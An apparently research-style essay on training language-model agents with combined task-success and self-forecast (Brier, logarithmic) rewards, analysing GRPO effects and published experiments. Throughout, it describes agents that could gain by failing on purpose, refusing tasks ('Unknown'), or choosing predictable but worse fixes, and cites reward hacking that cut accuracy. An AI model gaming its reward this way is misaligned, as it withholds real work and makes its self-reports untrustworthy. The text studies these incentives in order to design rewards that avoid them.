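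Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule, a payment that forms a proper scoring rule when added to the forecaster's own benefit. Here the mayor can deduct 0.2 whenever the forecast moves the ceremony indoors, but she has to know the size of the kickback. If she thinks it is 0.15, the forecaster still gains 0.05 by moving the ceremony, and will exaggerate whenever the true chance is between about 0.28 and 0.5. Quadrupling the Brier penalty narrows that range to between 0.39 and 0.5. Boutilier proves general bounds of this kind and shows that the penalty needs to be steep only near the forecasts at which the decision changes.

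The remedy would be harmful if applied literally to a self-forecasting agent. The agent's stake is its task reward, and if a developer cancelled it, only the forecast score would remain, and the agent would do best by failing on purpose. Making the total payment proper is enough for Boutilier's expert, who can't change the weather, but when the agent does the work, the total must also rise with success.

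Compensation becomes useful when a developer acts on the forecast. Suppose the developer stops every run with a forecast below 0.3, stopped runs earn 0, and w = 1. An agent with p = 0.2 gets nothing for an honest forecast but 0.03 on average for claiming 0.3, so it exaggerates. Rewarding every stopped run with 0.09, which is what an honest attempt earns on average at p = 0.3, removes this incentive. This has two drawbacks. First, the developer never learns whether a stopped run would have succeeded, so it can't reward precise forecasts below the cut-off. Boutilier's model avoids this problem by assuming that the principal always sees the outcome. Second, an agent with p just above 0.3 gains so little by continuing that a slight aversion to effort would make it ask to be stopped.

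### Forecasts that sway other people

Research on performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the event through other people's reactions, deals mostly with a different problem, that an inaccurate forecast can score better than an accurate one. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 0.2 + 0.5q when a newspaper forecasts q. Only a forecast of 0.4 would be accurate. The average Brier penalty is 0.2 + 0.1q, so the forecaster does best by forecasting 0, although the chance of a run is then 20%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has cases like this, where there is one accurate forecast but a different forecast scores higher.

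For yes-or-no events, a designer can choose a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as desired, provided that the forecast has only a limited influence on the outcome. However, the stakes must then vary exponentially across the range of probabilities, so a model might learn to forecast well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

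These remedies don't transfer to deliberate failure, because they reduce forecasting error, and an agent that predicts failure and then fails on purpose makes no such error. The rules that Chan constructed to avoid manipulation don't transfer either. His model uses particular formulas for how a forecast changes the event, and an agent that does the work itself doesn't have to follow those formulas.

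Oesterheld and colleagues make one observation that does apply here, which is that among several forecasts that would each come true, a forecaster prefers either the highest or the lowest. If a developer makes the honest value rise with p, the agent prefers the forecast in which it succeeds. They also describe training procedures that hold the event's probability fixed while adjusting the forecast. This removes the incentive to steer the event, much as separating the roles of forecaster and actor would.

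Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes competition instead. Several experts predict what would follow from each action, and their scores are zero-sum, so none of them benefits from pushing the principal towards a predictable action. This works less well when one competitor also does the task. Suppose an agent receives 1 for success plus w times its forecast score, which is its rival's Brier penalty minus its own. The rival sees only the task and forecasts the agent's usual success probability, p. If the agent makes an honest attempt and also forecasts p, the penalties cancel and it earns p on average. If it secretly plans to fail and forecasts 0, it earns wp², which is more than p whenever p is above 1/w. Any weight above 1 would therefore make deliberate failure more rewarding than an honest attempt on the easiest tasks. A rival that sees the finished work before forecasting would have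 a better chance of removing this advantage.

### How training differs from paying people

All these schemes assume that someone's preferences are known. Boutilier's requires the expert's preferences, and the basic model of Shi and colleagues requires the principal's, though they extend it to uncertain preferences. A developer seems better placed to know the relevant preferences, having written the reward. But these schemes protect only what the grader measures. If the grader accepts a program that passes the tests but breaks something else, a sabotage-proof reward still gives the agent an incentive to write that program.

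Most of the results also assume that the agent is risk neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average reward. Under a quadratic rule that pays 100 minus 100 times the squared error, a forecast of 0.5 earns 75 whatever happens. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses this certainty to show that the rule isn't proper for people who dislike risk. For example, a forecaster whose utility is the square root of the payment would report about 83% for an event they believe has a 90% chance.

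Adding a task reward changes the direction in which risk aversion distorts forecasts. At w = 1, the forecast that earns the same after success and failure is 0, not 0.5, so a risk-averse agent understates its chances. With p = 0.5 and utility −e^(−reward), it would forecast about 0.34. But as long as D(q) is never negative, success earns at least as much as failure after every forecast, so any agent that prefers more reward to less has no reason to fail, whatever its attitude to risk. Likewise, in Weitzman's scheme, risk aversion makes the manager choose a more cautious target, but extra output still earns the manager more.

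Standard reinforcement learning aims to maximize average reward, so it is risk-neutral in principle, but methods that rescale rewards within a group of attempts can depart from risk neutrality.

These models usually cover a single payment or, like Weitzman's, treat each payment separately. Training gives rewards many thousands of times, but it normally credits each attempt only with its own reward. A developer who moves to harder tasks as the model improves is therefore unlikely to give it the Soviet manager's reason for holding back. An agent could still have that reason if its reward is added up over a long series of tasks and its early successes make the later ones harder.

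## Why can a safe weighting still teach a model to give up?

With the Brier reward at w = 1, the agent earns most by trying and forecasting truthfully. But group-relative training (GRPO) compares individual attempts, not whole strategies. It draws several attempts at one task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and makes the above-average attempts more likely. The model therefore learns only from the attempts in the group, which may all be failures on a hard task.

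### Eight attempts at a hard question

Suppose a model works through the problem and forecasts 0.5 in six of eight attempts, but answers "Unknown" and forecasts 0 in the other two. The table shows each attempt's reward at w = 1, with its difference from the group average in brackets.

| Attempt | All eight fail | One serious attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, succeeds | – | 0.75 (+0.81) |
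| Serious, fails | −0.25 (−0.06) | −0.25 (−0.19) |
| "Unknown" | 0 (+0.19) | 0 (+0.06) |

If the developer rewarded success alone, a group of eight failures would teach the model nothing, because every attempt would score 0. With the Brier penalty, the refusals score higher than the other responses. The model should learn to forecast lower, since 0.5 was too high. But GRPO gives every token of a response the same credit, as Bereket and Leskovec (2025) point out in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. Training therefore also makes refusal more likely, unless the developer assigns the two rewards to separate parts of the output.

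Groups in which all eight attempts fail are common on hard tasks. They occur 43% of the time when the success probability p is 0.1, and 66% when it is 0.05.

The one successful attempt gets by far the strongest push, but the refusals still score slightly above average because the serious attempts are overconfident. At w = 1, an attempt with forecast q and true success probability p earns q(2p − q) on average, which is negative whenever q is more than twice p. Here one serious attempt in six succeeded, and the forecast of 0.5 is three times that rate.

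The theorem of Damani and colleagues ranks answers by the reward they earn when forecasts are truthful, but models usually start training with forecasts that are far too high. The figures below are for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that Tan and colleagues used, just before reinforcement learning. The last column is the success rate divided by the average Brier score. At this weight, the model's average attempt earns the same as a refusal with a forecast of 0.

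| Dataset | Success rate | Average forecast | Average reward at w = 1 | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath | 16% | 0.93 | −0.56 | 0.23 |
| BigMath | 25% | 0.95 | −0.43 | 0.37 |
| Modified HotpotQA | 28% | 0.81 | −0.23 | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 44% | 0.90 | −0.02 | 0.95 |

On all four datasets, the model would at first have earned more reward by refusing every question. It could raise its reward either by lowering its forecasts or by trying less often. Lowering its forecasts eventually earns more, but on a task with p = 0.1 the final advantage over refusing is only 0.01.

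In practice, models trained at w = 1 have mostly learned to lower their forecasts. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Tan's model reached 41% accuracy with the Brier reward and 42% with success-only training. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) reports 73.1% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks with the Brier reward and 70.3% with success-only training. Three other rewards that score each forecast against its own answer gave about 72%. So a safe weight doesn't usually teach a model to give up, but some details of training make that more likely.

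### Scaling the two rewards separately

A developer may want to put the success reward and the forecast reward on the same scale before adding them. One way is to normalize each reward separately, subtracting its group average and dividing by its standard deviation within the group. This can remove the incentive to succeed, even though it appears to weight the two rewards equally.

Suppose every attempt in a group states the same forecast q. Writing a for the outcome (1 or 0), the Brier reward is

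−(q − a)² = −q² − (1 − 2q)a

If q is below 0.5, the forecast reward is 1 − 2q lower when an attempt succeeds than when it fails, while the success reward is 1 higher. Once the developer scales both rewards to unit spread within the group, one is exactly the negative of the other, so they sum to zero for every attempt.

Take eight attempts that all forecast 0.2, one of which succeeds:

| Credit relative to the group | The success | Each failure |
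|---|---|---|
| Raw sum at w = 1 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Success reward, scaled | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| Brier reward, scaled | −2.65 | 0.38 |
| The two scaled rewards added | 0 | 0 |
| Raw sum, scaled as a whole | 2.65 | −0.38 |

The raw sum pays 2q more for a success than for a failure, or 0.4 here, so the success still earns credit. Separate scaling destroys that margin because it changes the weight. The Brier reward has only 1 − 2q times the spread of the success reward, so dividing by its spread is equivalent to using

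w = 1/(1 − 2q)

This is the weight at which the value of success after the forecast, D(q) = 1 − w + 2wq, equals zero. It is 1.25 at a forecast of 0.1 and 5 at a forecast of 0.4. At forecasts above 0.5, the two rewards agree, and separate scaling strengthens the incentive to succeed. The agent therefore loses the incentive to succeed on exactly the tasks where it expects to fail.

Real groups contain a mixture of forecasts, so the cancellation is seldom complete. A developer who scales the rewards separately can avoid it by giving the scaled success reward the larger weight. Adding the raw rewards first and then scaling the total also avoids it, as the last row of the table shows.

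### Dividing the total by its spread

Standard GRPO scales the total reward, which causes a different problem. The scaling magnifies small differences in groups where the rewards are nearly equal, and on hard tasks those are the groups in which every attempt failed.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can reverse the incentive even when the forecasts are truthful. Suppose a group contains six serious attempts, each with a 0.1 chance of success and a forecast of 0.1, and two refusals that forecast 0. At w = 1, a success earns 0.19, a failed attempt −0.01 and a refusal 0. If the developer subtracts only the group's average, refusals score 0.0075 below it on average over many such groups, so training correctly discourages them. If the developer also divides by the standard deviation, refusals score an average of 0.76 standard deviations above the group's average, so training encourages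 them.

This happens because all six serious attempts fail in 53% of groups. The rewards in these groups differ by only 0.01, but dividing by the group's spread enlarges that difference until the spread is 1. Groups with a single success start with about fifteen times as much spread, so the division enlarges their differences far less. With the same mix of attempts, refusals still come out ahead at p = 0.2, but serious attempts do at p = 0.3.

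A smaller w doesn't solve this. When every attempt in a group fails, the whole reward is proportional to w, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels w. In the example with p = 0.1, refusals come out ahead at any positive w, unless w is so small that the constant GRPO adds to the standard deviation is much larger than the differences in reward.

Bereket and Leskovec found that the same division distorts forecasts. They trained models only to forecast, using a logarithmic reward, on events that the models couldn't influence. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own true probability, standard GRPO drove forecasts to the lowest permitted value when the true probability was below one half and to the highest when it was above. Leaving out the division cut the calibration error from 0.24 to 0.002. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict whether perturbing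 a gene would have a strong effect on cells. Its calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, while accuracy at a cut-off of one half barely changed.

They attribute this to dividing by the spread of the rewards, which gives successes and failures different weights. When the forecasts cluster above one half, rewards are more widely spread for failures than for successes. The division then shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for being right, so the forecasts rise further. Below one half, the same effect pushes them towards 0.

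The result doesn't carry over exactly to a self-forecasting agent. In these experiments, all forecasts in a group were scored against the same outcome, whereas an agent's attempts can succeed or fail separately. But when all the attempts in a group fail, they do share one outcome. Pushing forecasts towards 0 is also particularly harmful at w = 1, because an agent that has forecast 0 gains nothing by succeeding.

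Tan and colleagues dropped the division in all their runs, citing this finding as their reason. Damani and colleagues also trained with a modified form of GRPO.

### The Brier-log hybrid on DeepMath

Dropping the division doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the task well. The Brier-log hybrid passes the test for a safe rule, but when Tan's group used it to train a Qwen 2.5 model on DeepMath, that model did much worse than the others.

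| Training reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18% | 14% | 20% | 16% |
| Success only | 53% | 39% | 42% | 42% |
| Brier, w = 1 | 51% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 33% | 23% | 29% | 26% |

The hybrid model improved on its starting point, so it hadn't abandoned the task. It seems instead to have learned too slowly, and Tan and colleagues offer an explanation along these lines in their appendix. Before reinforcement learning, the model's less confident answers were already somewhat more likely to be wrong. A rule that heavily penalizes confident errors gives these less confident answers higher rewards. As training produces more of them, fewer attempts succeed, and the model has fewer correct solutions to learn from.

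The starting model's forecasts averaged 0.93, but it failed five times in six. The hybrid penalizes such confident errors more heavily than the Brier reward does, so it pushed the model away from confident attempts much more strongly.

Tan's group also suggest that refusals may play a part, but they counted refusals only for two other models. On the hardest questions in modified HotpotQA, where both relevant source paragraphs are missing, the rates were:

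| Training reward | Qwen 3: refused | Qwen 3: correct | Gemma 4: refused | Gemma 4: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 11% | 42% | 9% |
| Success only | 6% | 21% | 0.3% | 17% |
| Brier, w = 1 | 25% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 26% | 18% | 26% | 18% |

None of these safe rewards made the models refuse more often than they did before training. But success-only training nearly eliminated refusals, while the hybrid reward left many in place. The Brier reward also left many in place for Qwen 3, but not for Gemma 4. Refusals lower accuracy by less than the refusal rate, because a model forced to guess on these questions is usually wrong.

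The hybrid's poor result may not generalize. When Tan's group trained Qwen 3 on DeepMath, the hybrid model scored 74% and the success-only model 45%. That comparison is unreliable because more than half of the success-only model's outputs had an invalid format. Still, the Brier model had fewer format errors and scored 70%, so there is no sign that the hybrid lowered Qwen 3's score.

A developer who checked only calibration measures would have missed the problem with Qwen 2.5. The hybrid model solved a third fewer problems than the model trained with the Brier reward, but it had a better Brier score (0.185 versus 0.224) and a better calibration error (0.027 versus 0.047).

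### When the model stops trying

Giving up early can become self-sustaining. Suppose serious attempts succeed 10% of the time. If all eight attempts in a group are serious, 57% of groups contain a success. That share falls to 18% if the model tries only a quarter of the time, and to 4% if it tries one time in twenty. The remaining groups contain only failures, and in those the forecast reward favours refusing. Once all eight attempts are refusals with a forecast of 0, their rewards are equal and the model stops learning from that task.

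Success-only training also teaches the model nothing when every attempt in a group fails, but it does no damage, because the model stays unchanged until an attempt succeeds.

The model also loses the improvement that practice would have brought. Damani's theorem compares the answers a model can give at its current level of knowledge, so it leaves out this improvement. Success-only training on DeepMath raised accuracy from 16% to 42%, so some problems that looked nearly hopeless at the start must have become manageable. A model that refuses such problems early on gets no evidence that it could learn to solve them.

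Training can only reinforce refusals that the model produces during training, which may explain why one unsafe reward, the logarithmic reward at w = 1, affected Qwen 3 differently on two datasets. On modified HotpotQA, it raised refusals from 13% to 40%. On DeepMath, where the starting model refused only 3% of questions, refusals fell below 1% and accuracy reached 79%. A low starting rate doesn't always prevent refusals from increasing, though. When Tan's group rewarded forecasts alone on DeepMath, again with the logarithmic rule, refusals rose above 99%.

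Forecasts can get stuck too. In some runs on modified HotpotQA, the average forecast settled near 0.1 and stayed there for hundreds of steps while accuracy improved. The model would explain that its answer came directly from a source, then state a confidence of 10 out of 100. Tan and colleagues think that the model had misread the scale as running from 0 to 10, and that low forecasts had earned more reward early in training. Higher reward for low forecasts can't explain every case, because one of the stuck runs rewarded only success. The problem mostly disappeared when they repeated the runs, so chance events in training can matter as much as which policy would earn the most reward.

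### What a developer can change

Tan and colleagues tested a smaller weight with the logarithmic rule. On DeepMath, Qwen 2.5 solved almost nothing at w = 1 and 43% of problems at w = 0.188, slightly more than with success-only training. Because w = 1 is unsafe and w = 0.188 is safe, this doesn't show how much a developer gains by lowering the weight within the safe range. The break-even weights suggest that the gain could be large early in training. On DeepMath, the starting model's average attempt would have earned more than a refusal only if w had been below 0.23.

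The closest evidence from within the safe range comes from Overconfidence-4, a rule with milder penalties for high forecasts. On DeepMath, it gave 43% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.016, both better than Brier at w = 1. But with Qwen 3 on modified HotpotQA, it left the model more overconfident than Brier did.

A developer could train for success first and add the forecast reward once the model solves more tasks. Groups would then contain more successes and, judging by the refusal rates above, fewer refusals for the forecast reward to reinforce. All of Tan's runs used one fixed reward throughout, but their success-only models show the conditions under which a later forecast reward would start. With success-only training, the break-even weight rises from 0.23 to 0.75 on DeepMath and from 0.55 to 0.77 on modified HotpotQA. Both are still below 1 because this training leaves the model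 overconfident. Raising w gradually would therefore be safer than switching it straight to 1.

If the forecast reward were added only after success-only training, the model would have to learn forecasting almost from nothing. After success-only training on DeepMath, its forecasts distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

Before training a model on the combined reward, Damani and colleagues tried giving it brief practice at forecasting, using 500 worked examples with written analyses of their uncertainty. On mathematics, accuracy barely changed (72.2% with this warm-up, 72.7% without) and calibration error fell from 0.10 to 0.08. On other subjects, accuracy dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because the warm-up made the model forget other skills. Rodriguez and Rohrbach report a similar drop outside mathematics, from 56.6% to 50.0%.

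**Choosing tasks or drawing more attempts.** Discarding every group in which all attempts fail would remove the most misleading signal, but it would also bias the forecasts. With eight attempts and p = 0.05, the remaining groups have an average success rate of 15%, so the model would learn to forecast three times its true chance of success. A developer can avoid this bias by first estimating difficulty from separate attempts and setting aside the hardest tasks until the model has improved. Larger groups also help, because at p = 0.05 all attempts fail in 66% of groups of eight but in only 19% of groups of 32, the size Damani and colleagues used.

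Rodriguez and Rohrbach pool answers to many questions and find the confidence threshold above which the error rate stays acceptable. They reward a correct answer if its forecast is above the threshold and a wrong answer if its forecast is below it. When every answer in a group is wrong, this reward still pulls forecasts towards 0. With a threshold of 0.5 and the squared-distance version of the reward, a wrong answer earns 0.04 for a forecast of 0.3 and 0.25 for a forecast of 0. But they also reward the model for spreading its forecasts over the whole range, which would penalize a model that forecast 0 for everything. Their method matched the Brier reward's 73.1% accuracy on mathematics. It also raised the share of questions the model could answer while keeping errors to at most 5%, from 0.8% to 42.4%.

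## Can task success be made to dominate the forecast reward?

Most developers who train a self-forecasting agent care more about the task than about the forecast. They could try to build that preference into the reward by giving task success lexicographic priority, so that forecast accuracy only breaks ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letters only when their first letters match.

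Making task success dominate the forecast reward can mean two things. Under outcome priority, every successful attempt scores at least as much as every failed one, whatever the forecasts. Under policy priority, the strategy with the higher chance of success earns more on average, and forecast accuracy matters only between strategies that succeed equally often.

Outcome priority is easy to achieve. Under the Brier penalty, the lowest reward for a success is 1 − w and the highest reward for a failure is 0, both at a forecast of 0. Outcome priority therefore holds exactly when w is at most 1, and every success gets strictly more reward than any failure when w is below 1. For any other proper rule, comparing the rewards for success and failure at a forecast of 0 also determines whether outcome priority holds, as in the test for safe rules.

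Policy priority is a stronger condition, and a weight of 1 or less doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug in two ways. An elaborate fix works 60% of the time, but the agent can't tell whether it has worked. A plain fix works 58% of the time, and a quick local test shows the agent whether it has. At w = 1, the elaborate fix earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average. The plain fix earns 0.58, because the agent can forecast 0 or 1 and always be right. The agent earns more on average from the plain fix at any w above about 0.083.

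This doesn't contradict the theorem of Damani and colleagues, which compares answers that each have one known probability of being right. Here the agent chooses a method before it learns which forecast it will be able to make.

The agent gives up at most w·p(1 − p) of its success rate for predictability, where p is the success probability of the most successful method. With a truthful forecast, that method earns at least p − w·p(1 − p), and no method can earn more than its own success rate. The loss is therefore never more than w/4, which is 25 percentage points at w = 1, about 8 at w = 1/3 and 2.5 at w = 0.1. Some developers would gladly give up two points of success to know which fixes work, but task success still wouldn't have lexicographic priority over the forecast reward.

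### Keeping the forecast score smaller than the lead

If the best action's payoff exceeds every other action's by at least a known amount, a forecast score with a range smaller than that amount can't change the agent's choice. Switching to a worse action would lose more payoff than the agent could gain in forecast score. The bound from Boeken and colleagues, discussed under costly effort, rests on this reasoning.

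In one of their examples, one action succeeds half the time and another succeeds a quarter of the time. A forecaster scored only by the Brier penalty expects to lose 0.25 if it describes both truthfully, because the decision-maker then takes the better action. If it claims that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker switches to the worse one, and the forecaster expects to lose only about 0.19. Adding the decision-maker's payoff to the forecaster's reward fixes the problem. The better action's expected payoff is 0.25 higher, so the bound allows any weight below 0.25 on the accuracy score. The true limit in this example is 4, because the two expected Brier penalties differ by only 0.0625.

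The guarantee of accuracy covers only forecasts about the action taken. Nobody observes what the rejected action would have done, so a wrong forecast about it carries no penalty. Boeken and colleagues suggest that a developer might know the lead when the choice is whether to do something drastic, such as a risky operation.

A self-forecasting agent's best behavior seldom has such a lead over the alternatives. The agent can always do slightly worse, for example by writing gibberish once in a hundred runs, so some alternatives are arbitrarily close to the best and the bound permits no positive weight. The bound is stricter than necessary for gibberish, because a Brier penalty with w at most 1 already keeps the agent from gaining by writing it.

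The pessimism is justified for the two bug fixes. If the elaborate fix works with probability 0.5 and the plain, testable one with a slightly lower probability, 0.5 − ε, the elaborate fix loses 0.25w to forecast penalties and the plain one loses nothing. The agent therefore picks the more successful fix only if w is below 4ε. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, no fixed positive weight gives policy priority in every case.

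### Capping the penalty

Another idea is to keep a large weight but cap the penalty on any one attempt at 1, so that it can never exceed the reward for success. This restores outcome priority, but the rule is no longer proper, because once the penalty reaches the cap, a worse forecast doesn't increase it.

When w = 1.5, the failure threshold is 1/3. With the cap, an agent whose success probability is between 1/3 and 2/3 still does best by forecasting it truthfully. Below 1/3 its best forecast is 0, and above 2/3 it is 1. At p = 0.3, the average penalty is 0.315 for a truthful forecast and 0.3 for a forecast of 0. So on exactly the tasks where the agent would have gained by failing without the cap, it now does equally well by trying or failing, but its best forecast is 0 whether its chance of success is 5% or 30%. When w is 2 or more, the best forecast is always 0 or 1.

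Lowering the cap to 0.9 gives the agent a small reason to try, but forecasts then stay truthful only between 0.4 and 0.6. Shrinking the whole penalty by choosing a smaller w avoids these problems.

### A reward with a built-in margin

*The Confidence Dichotomy* tested a smaller weight, w = 1/3, alongside a "margin-separated" reward that has its own coefficient for each outcome:

- after a success: 1 + b₁[1 − (1 − q)²]
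- after a failure: −b₂q²

A success always earns at least 1 and a failure never earns more than 0. If the two coefficients are equal, this is the familiar Brier reward in another form. With b₁ = b₂ = b, the success payment is 1 + b − b(1 − q)², and dividing both payments by 1 + b gives the Brier reward with

w = b/(1 + b)

This weight is below 1 for every b. Setting b = 1/2 gives w = 1/3, and b = 1 gives w = 1/2.

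Unequal coefficients distort the forecasts. The average reward is highest at

q = p·b₁ / [p·b₁ + (1 − p)·b₂]

When b₂ is twice b₁, an agent with an even chance of success maximizes its expected reward by forecasting 0.33, and one with an 80% chance does so by forecasting 0.67. By the first theorem of Tan and colleagues, a proper rule must have the same sensitivity whether it is calculated from the rewards for success or the rewards for failure. This rule is not proper because the two sensitivities are 2b₁ and 2b₂. The distortion doesn't weaken the incentive to succeed, since success is still worth at least 1 more than failure after every forecast. A developer who knows the coefficients can correct the forecast by multiplying its odds by b₂/b₁.

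The agents trained in these experiments answer questions using a search engine. The training questions came from Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA, and SimpleQA-verified is a separate set of 1,000 factual questions. Each cell below gives accuracy, then calibration error.

| Model, test set | Success only | Brier, w = 1 | Brier, w = 1/3 | Margin-separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, NQ | 43.1%, 0.53 | 22.3%, 0.09 | 44.5%, 0.31 | 45.5%, 0.30 |
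| Qwen 2.5 3B, HotpotQA | 27.4%, 0.70 | 24.3%, 0.15 | 28.5%, 0.33 | 29.2%, 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, SimpleQA | 34.8%, 0.61 | 21.2%, 0.03 | 35.8%, 0.20 | 36.6%, 0.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, NQ | 61.1%, 0.36 | 65.2%, 0.22 | 67.7%, 0.28 | 69.3%, 0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 54.8%, 0.42 | 48.7%, 0.33 | 52.8%, 0.37 | 56.8%, 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SimpleQA | 40.7%, 0.44 | 24.4%, 0.05 | 40.5%, 0.18 | 40.9%, 0.15 |
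| Qwen 3 4B, NQ | 45.7%, 0.45 | 28.5%, 0.12 | 44.2%, 0.27 | 45.5%, 0.27 |
| Qwen 3 4B, HotpotQA | 46.6%, 0.41 | 36.6%, 0.18 | 45.0%, 0.28 | 45.9%, 0.27 |
| Qwen 3 4B, SimpleQA | 42.2%, 0.29 | 33.1%, 0.04 | 40.1%, 0.13 | 41.8%, 0.11 |

At w = 1, accuracy fell in eight of the nine comparisons, in some cases by almost half, even though deliberate failure never earns more on average at that weight. The paper attributes the drop to reward hacking. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell by only about one point at the same weight, so w = 1 isn't always harmful, but without a margin the result seems to depend heavily on the details of training. The excellent calibration at w = 1 doesn't make up for the lost accuracy, because an agent can achieve it by failing predictably.

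The margin-separated reward beat w = 1/3 on both measures in all nine rows. With equal coefficients, the margin-separated reward would also be a Brier reward, so any advantage must come from a different effective weight, unequal coefficients, the overall scale of the reward or chance. Separating successes from failures can't explain the advantage, because w = 1/3 also separates them.

Both rewards left a large calibration error. In most of the trained runs, this error nearly equals the Brier score. For example, both are 0.303 in the margin-separated run for the 3B model on NQ. The two measures are equal when every forecast is 0 or 1, because each is then the share of wrong forecasts. The agents in these runs were therefore probably giving yes-or-no verdicts instead of probabilities.

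### Paying for forecasts only after success

A developer might try to make deliberate failure pointless by offering a forecast bonus only when the task succeeds:

reward = a·[1 + w(1 − (1 − q)²)]

Failure now earns 0 whatever the forecast, so the agent has an incentive to succeed. But the forecast affects the reward only when the agent succeeds, and the best forecast is then 1, so the agent always forecasts 1, even on a task it will almost certainly fail. This scheme is the margin-separated reward with b₂ = 0, and the formula for the best forecast gives q = 1 at every p. Paying the forecast reward only after failure leads to a constant forecast of 0.

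Gating on success works for some other rewards. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that rewards good reasoning about code only when the code is correct, so a model gets no reward for polished reasoning that produces wrong code. This can work because the quality of reasoning can be compared among successful runs alone. Judging a model's predicted probability of success requires the failed runs too. Yu and colleagues trained agents to forecast using only successful episodes, but those agents were predicting their own next actions, not whether they would succeed.

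### Training the forecast text alone

The rewards so far all add success and forecast accuracy into one number and apply it to the whole output. The alternative is to keep the two separate, so that success trains the text that does the task and the forecast score trains only the text that states the forecast. The forecast reward then doesn't affect the work, which is trained towards the highest chance of success. This is policy priority, and it also holds in the cases where a fixed weight fails, including the two bug fixes and the choice between a predictable patch and a better rewrite under partial credit. The drawback is that the agent no longer has a reason to make its work easy to check.

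In the cleanest comparison, Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for success on HotpotQA and trained it further on the Brier penalty alone. Accuracy fell to zero when this training adjusted the whole output, but stayed at 62.0% when it adjusted only the analysis of uncertainty and the stated confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
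| Then Brier penalty on the whole output | 0% | 0.00 | – |
| Then Brier penalty on the forecast text | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Combined reward, w = 1 | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Separate 7B forecaster | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Linear readout of the model's internal state | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The forecasts in the third row have a ranking score of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so they are hardly better than repeating the model's average success rate for every question. Damani's group offer two guesses about the cause. The success-only model may have been a poor starting point because its outputs had become too uniform, or the two rewards may help each other when a model learns both at once.

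Pavlenko and colleagues trained answers and forecasts together, with separate credit for each. This causes a problem in group-relative training, which compares each attempt with the average of its group, because a forecast's score depends on whether the answer before it was right. A forecast of 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.16 if the answer was right and 0.36 if it was wrong, so the same forecast looks good in one attempt and bad in another when both are compared with a common average. Pavlenko and colleagues therefore compare forecasts that follow right answers only with each other, and do the same for forecasts that follow wrong answers.

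On mathematics, accuracy was about the same as with the combined Brier reward, and calibration error was lower. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 75.1% of the MATH-500 problems with a calibration error of 0.032, compared with 75.0% and 0.043 under the combined reward. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 67.9% and 0.030, compared with 68.7% and 0.059.

The method has a flaw on hard tasks. If a group contains only one success, that success's forecast is compared only with itself, so it gets no credit, while the failures still push the forecast down. With groups of 32 and a true success probability of 0.05, the forecast settles at about 0.026, roughly half the true value. Leaving each attempt out of its own average would remove the bias, but a lone success would then need something else to be compared with.

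Applying the forecast reward only to the forecast text also widens the choice of scoring rules. When Pavlenko and colleagues added a logarithmic forecast reward to the success reward, the model often learned to refuse, answering "Unable to determine" with a confidence of 0.001. They saw no sign of this when they applied the logarithmic reward only to the forecast text. Accuracy on MATH-500 was then 69.7% after 512 training steps, lower than with the Brier rule, but it reached 76.7% after 1,024.

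### Is there a conflict to separate?

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from separation. Its results are for Qwen 3 8B trained on mathematics, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Combined Brier reward | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Their rewards, separate credit | 60.8% | 0.128 |
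| Their rewards, without separate credit | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The success-only model reached 60.4% when it wasn't asked to state a confidence, so separate training kept all of that accuracy. The pattern was the same for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, where success-only training reached 36.3%, the combined reward 28.8% and separate training 36.5%.

They explain the gap by a fundamental conflict. For an overconfident model whose forecasts are somewhat higher on right answers, they argue, any step that directly improves accuracy makes calibration worse. But their proof holds the success rate fixed while working out how a training step changes calibration, and an overconfident model can also close the gap by getting more answers right. Write q̄ for the average forecast and d for the difference between the average forecasts on right and wrong answers. If miscalibration is the squared gap between q̄ and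 p, their measure of agreement between the two goals, with the missing term restored, is

2(q̄ − p)·p(1 − p)·(1 − d)

Since d can't exceed 1, this is never negative for an overconfident model. The two goals don't conflict in the way the proof claims.

Something else must therefore have lowered accuracy in Ma's combined run, possibly the training set-up. Ma and colleagues used groups of eight and a version of group-relative training that divides rewards by their spread, which can favour refusals on hard tasks. Pavlenko and colleagues used groups of 32 without that division, and found little difference between combined and separate rewards. Separating the rewards may matter most when the rest of the training set-up is unfavourable.

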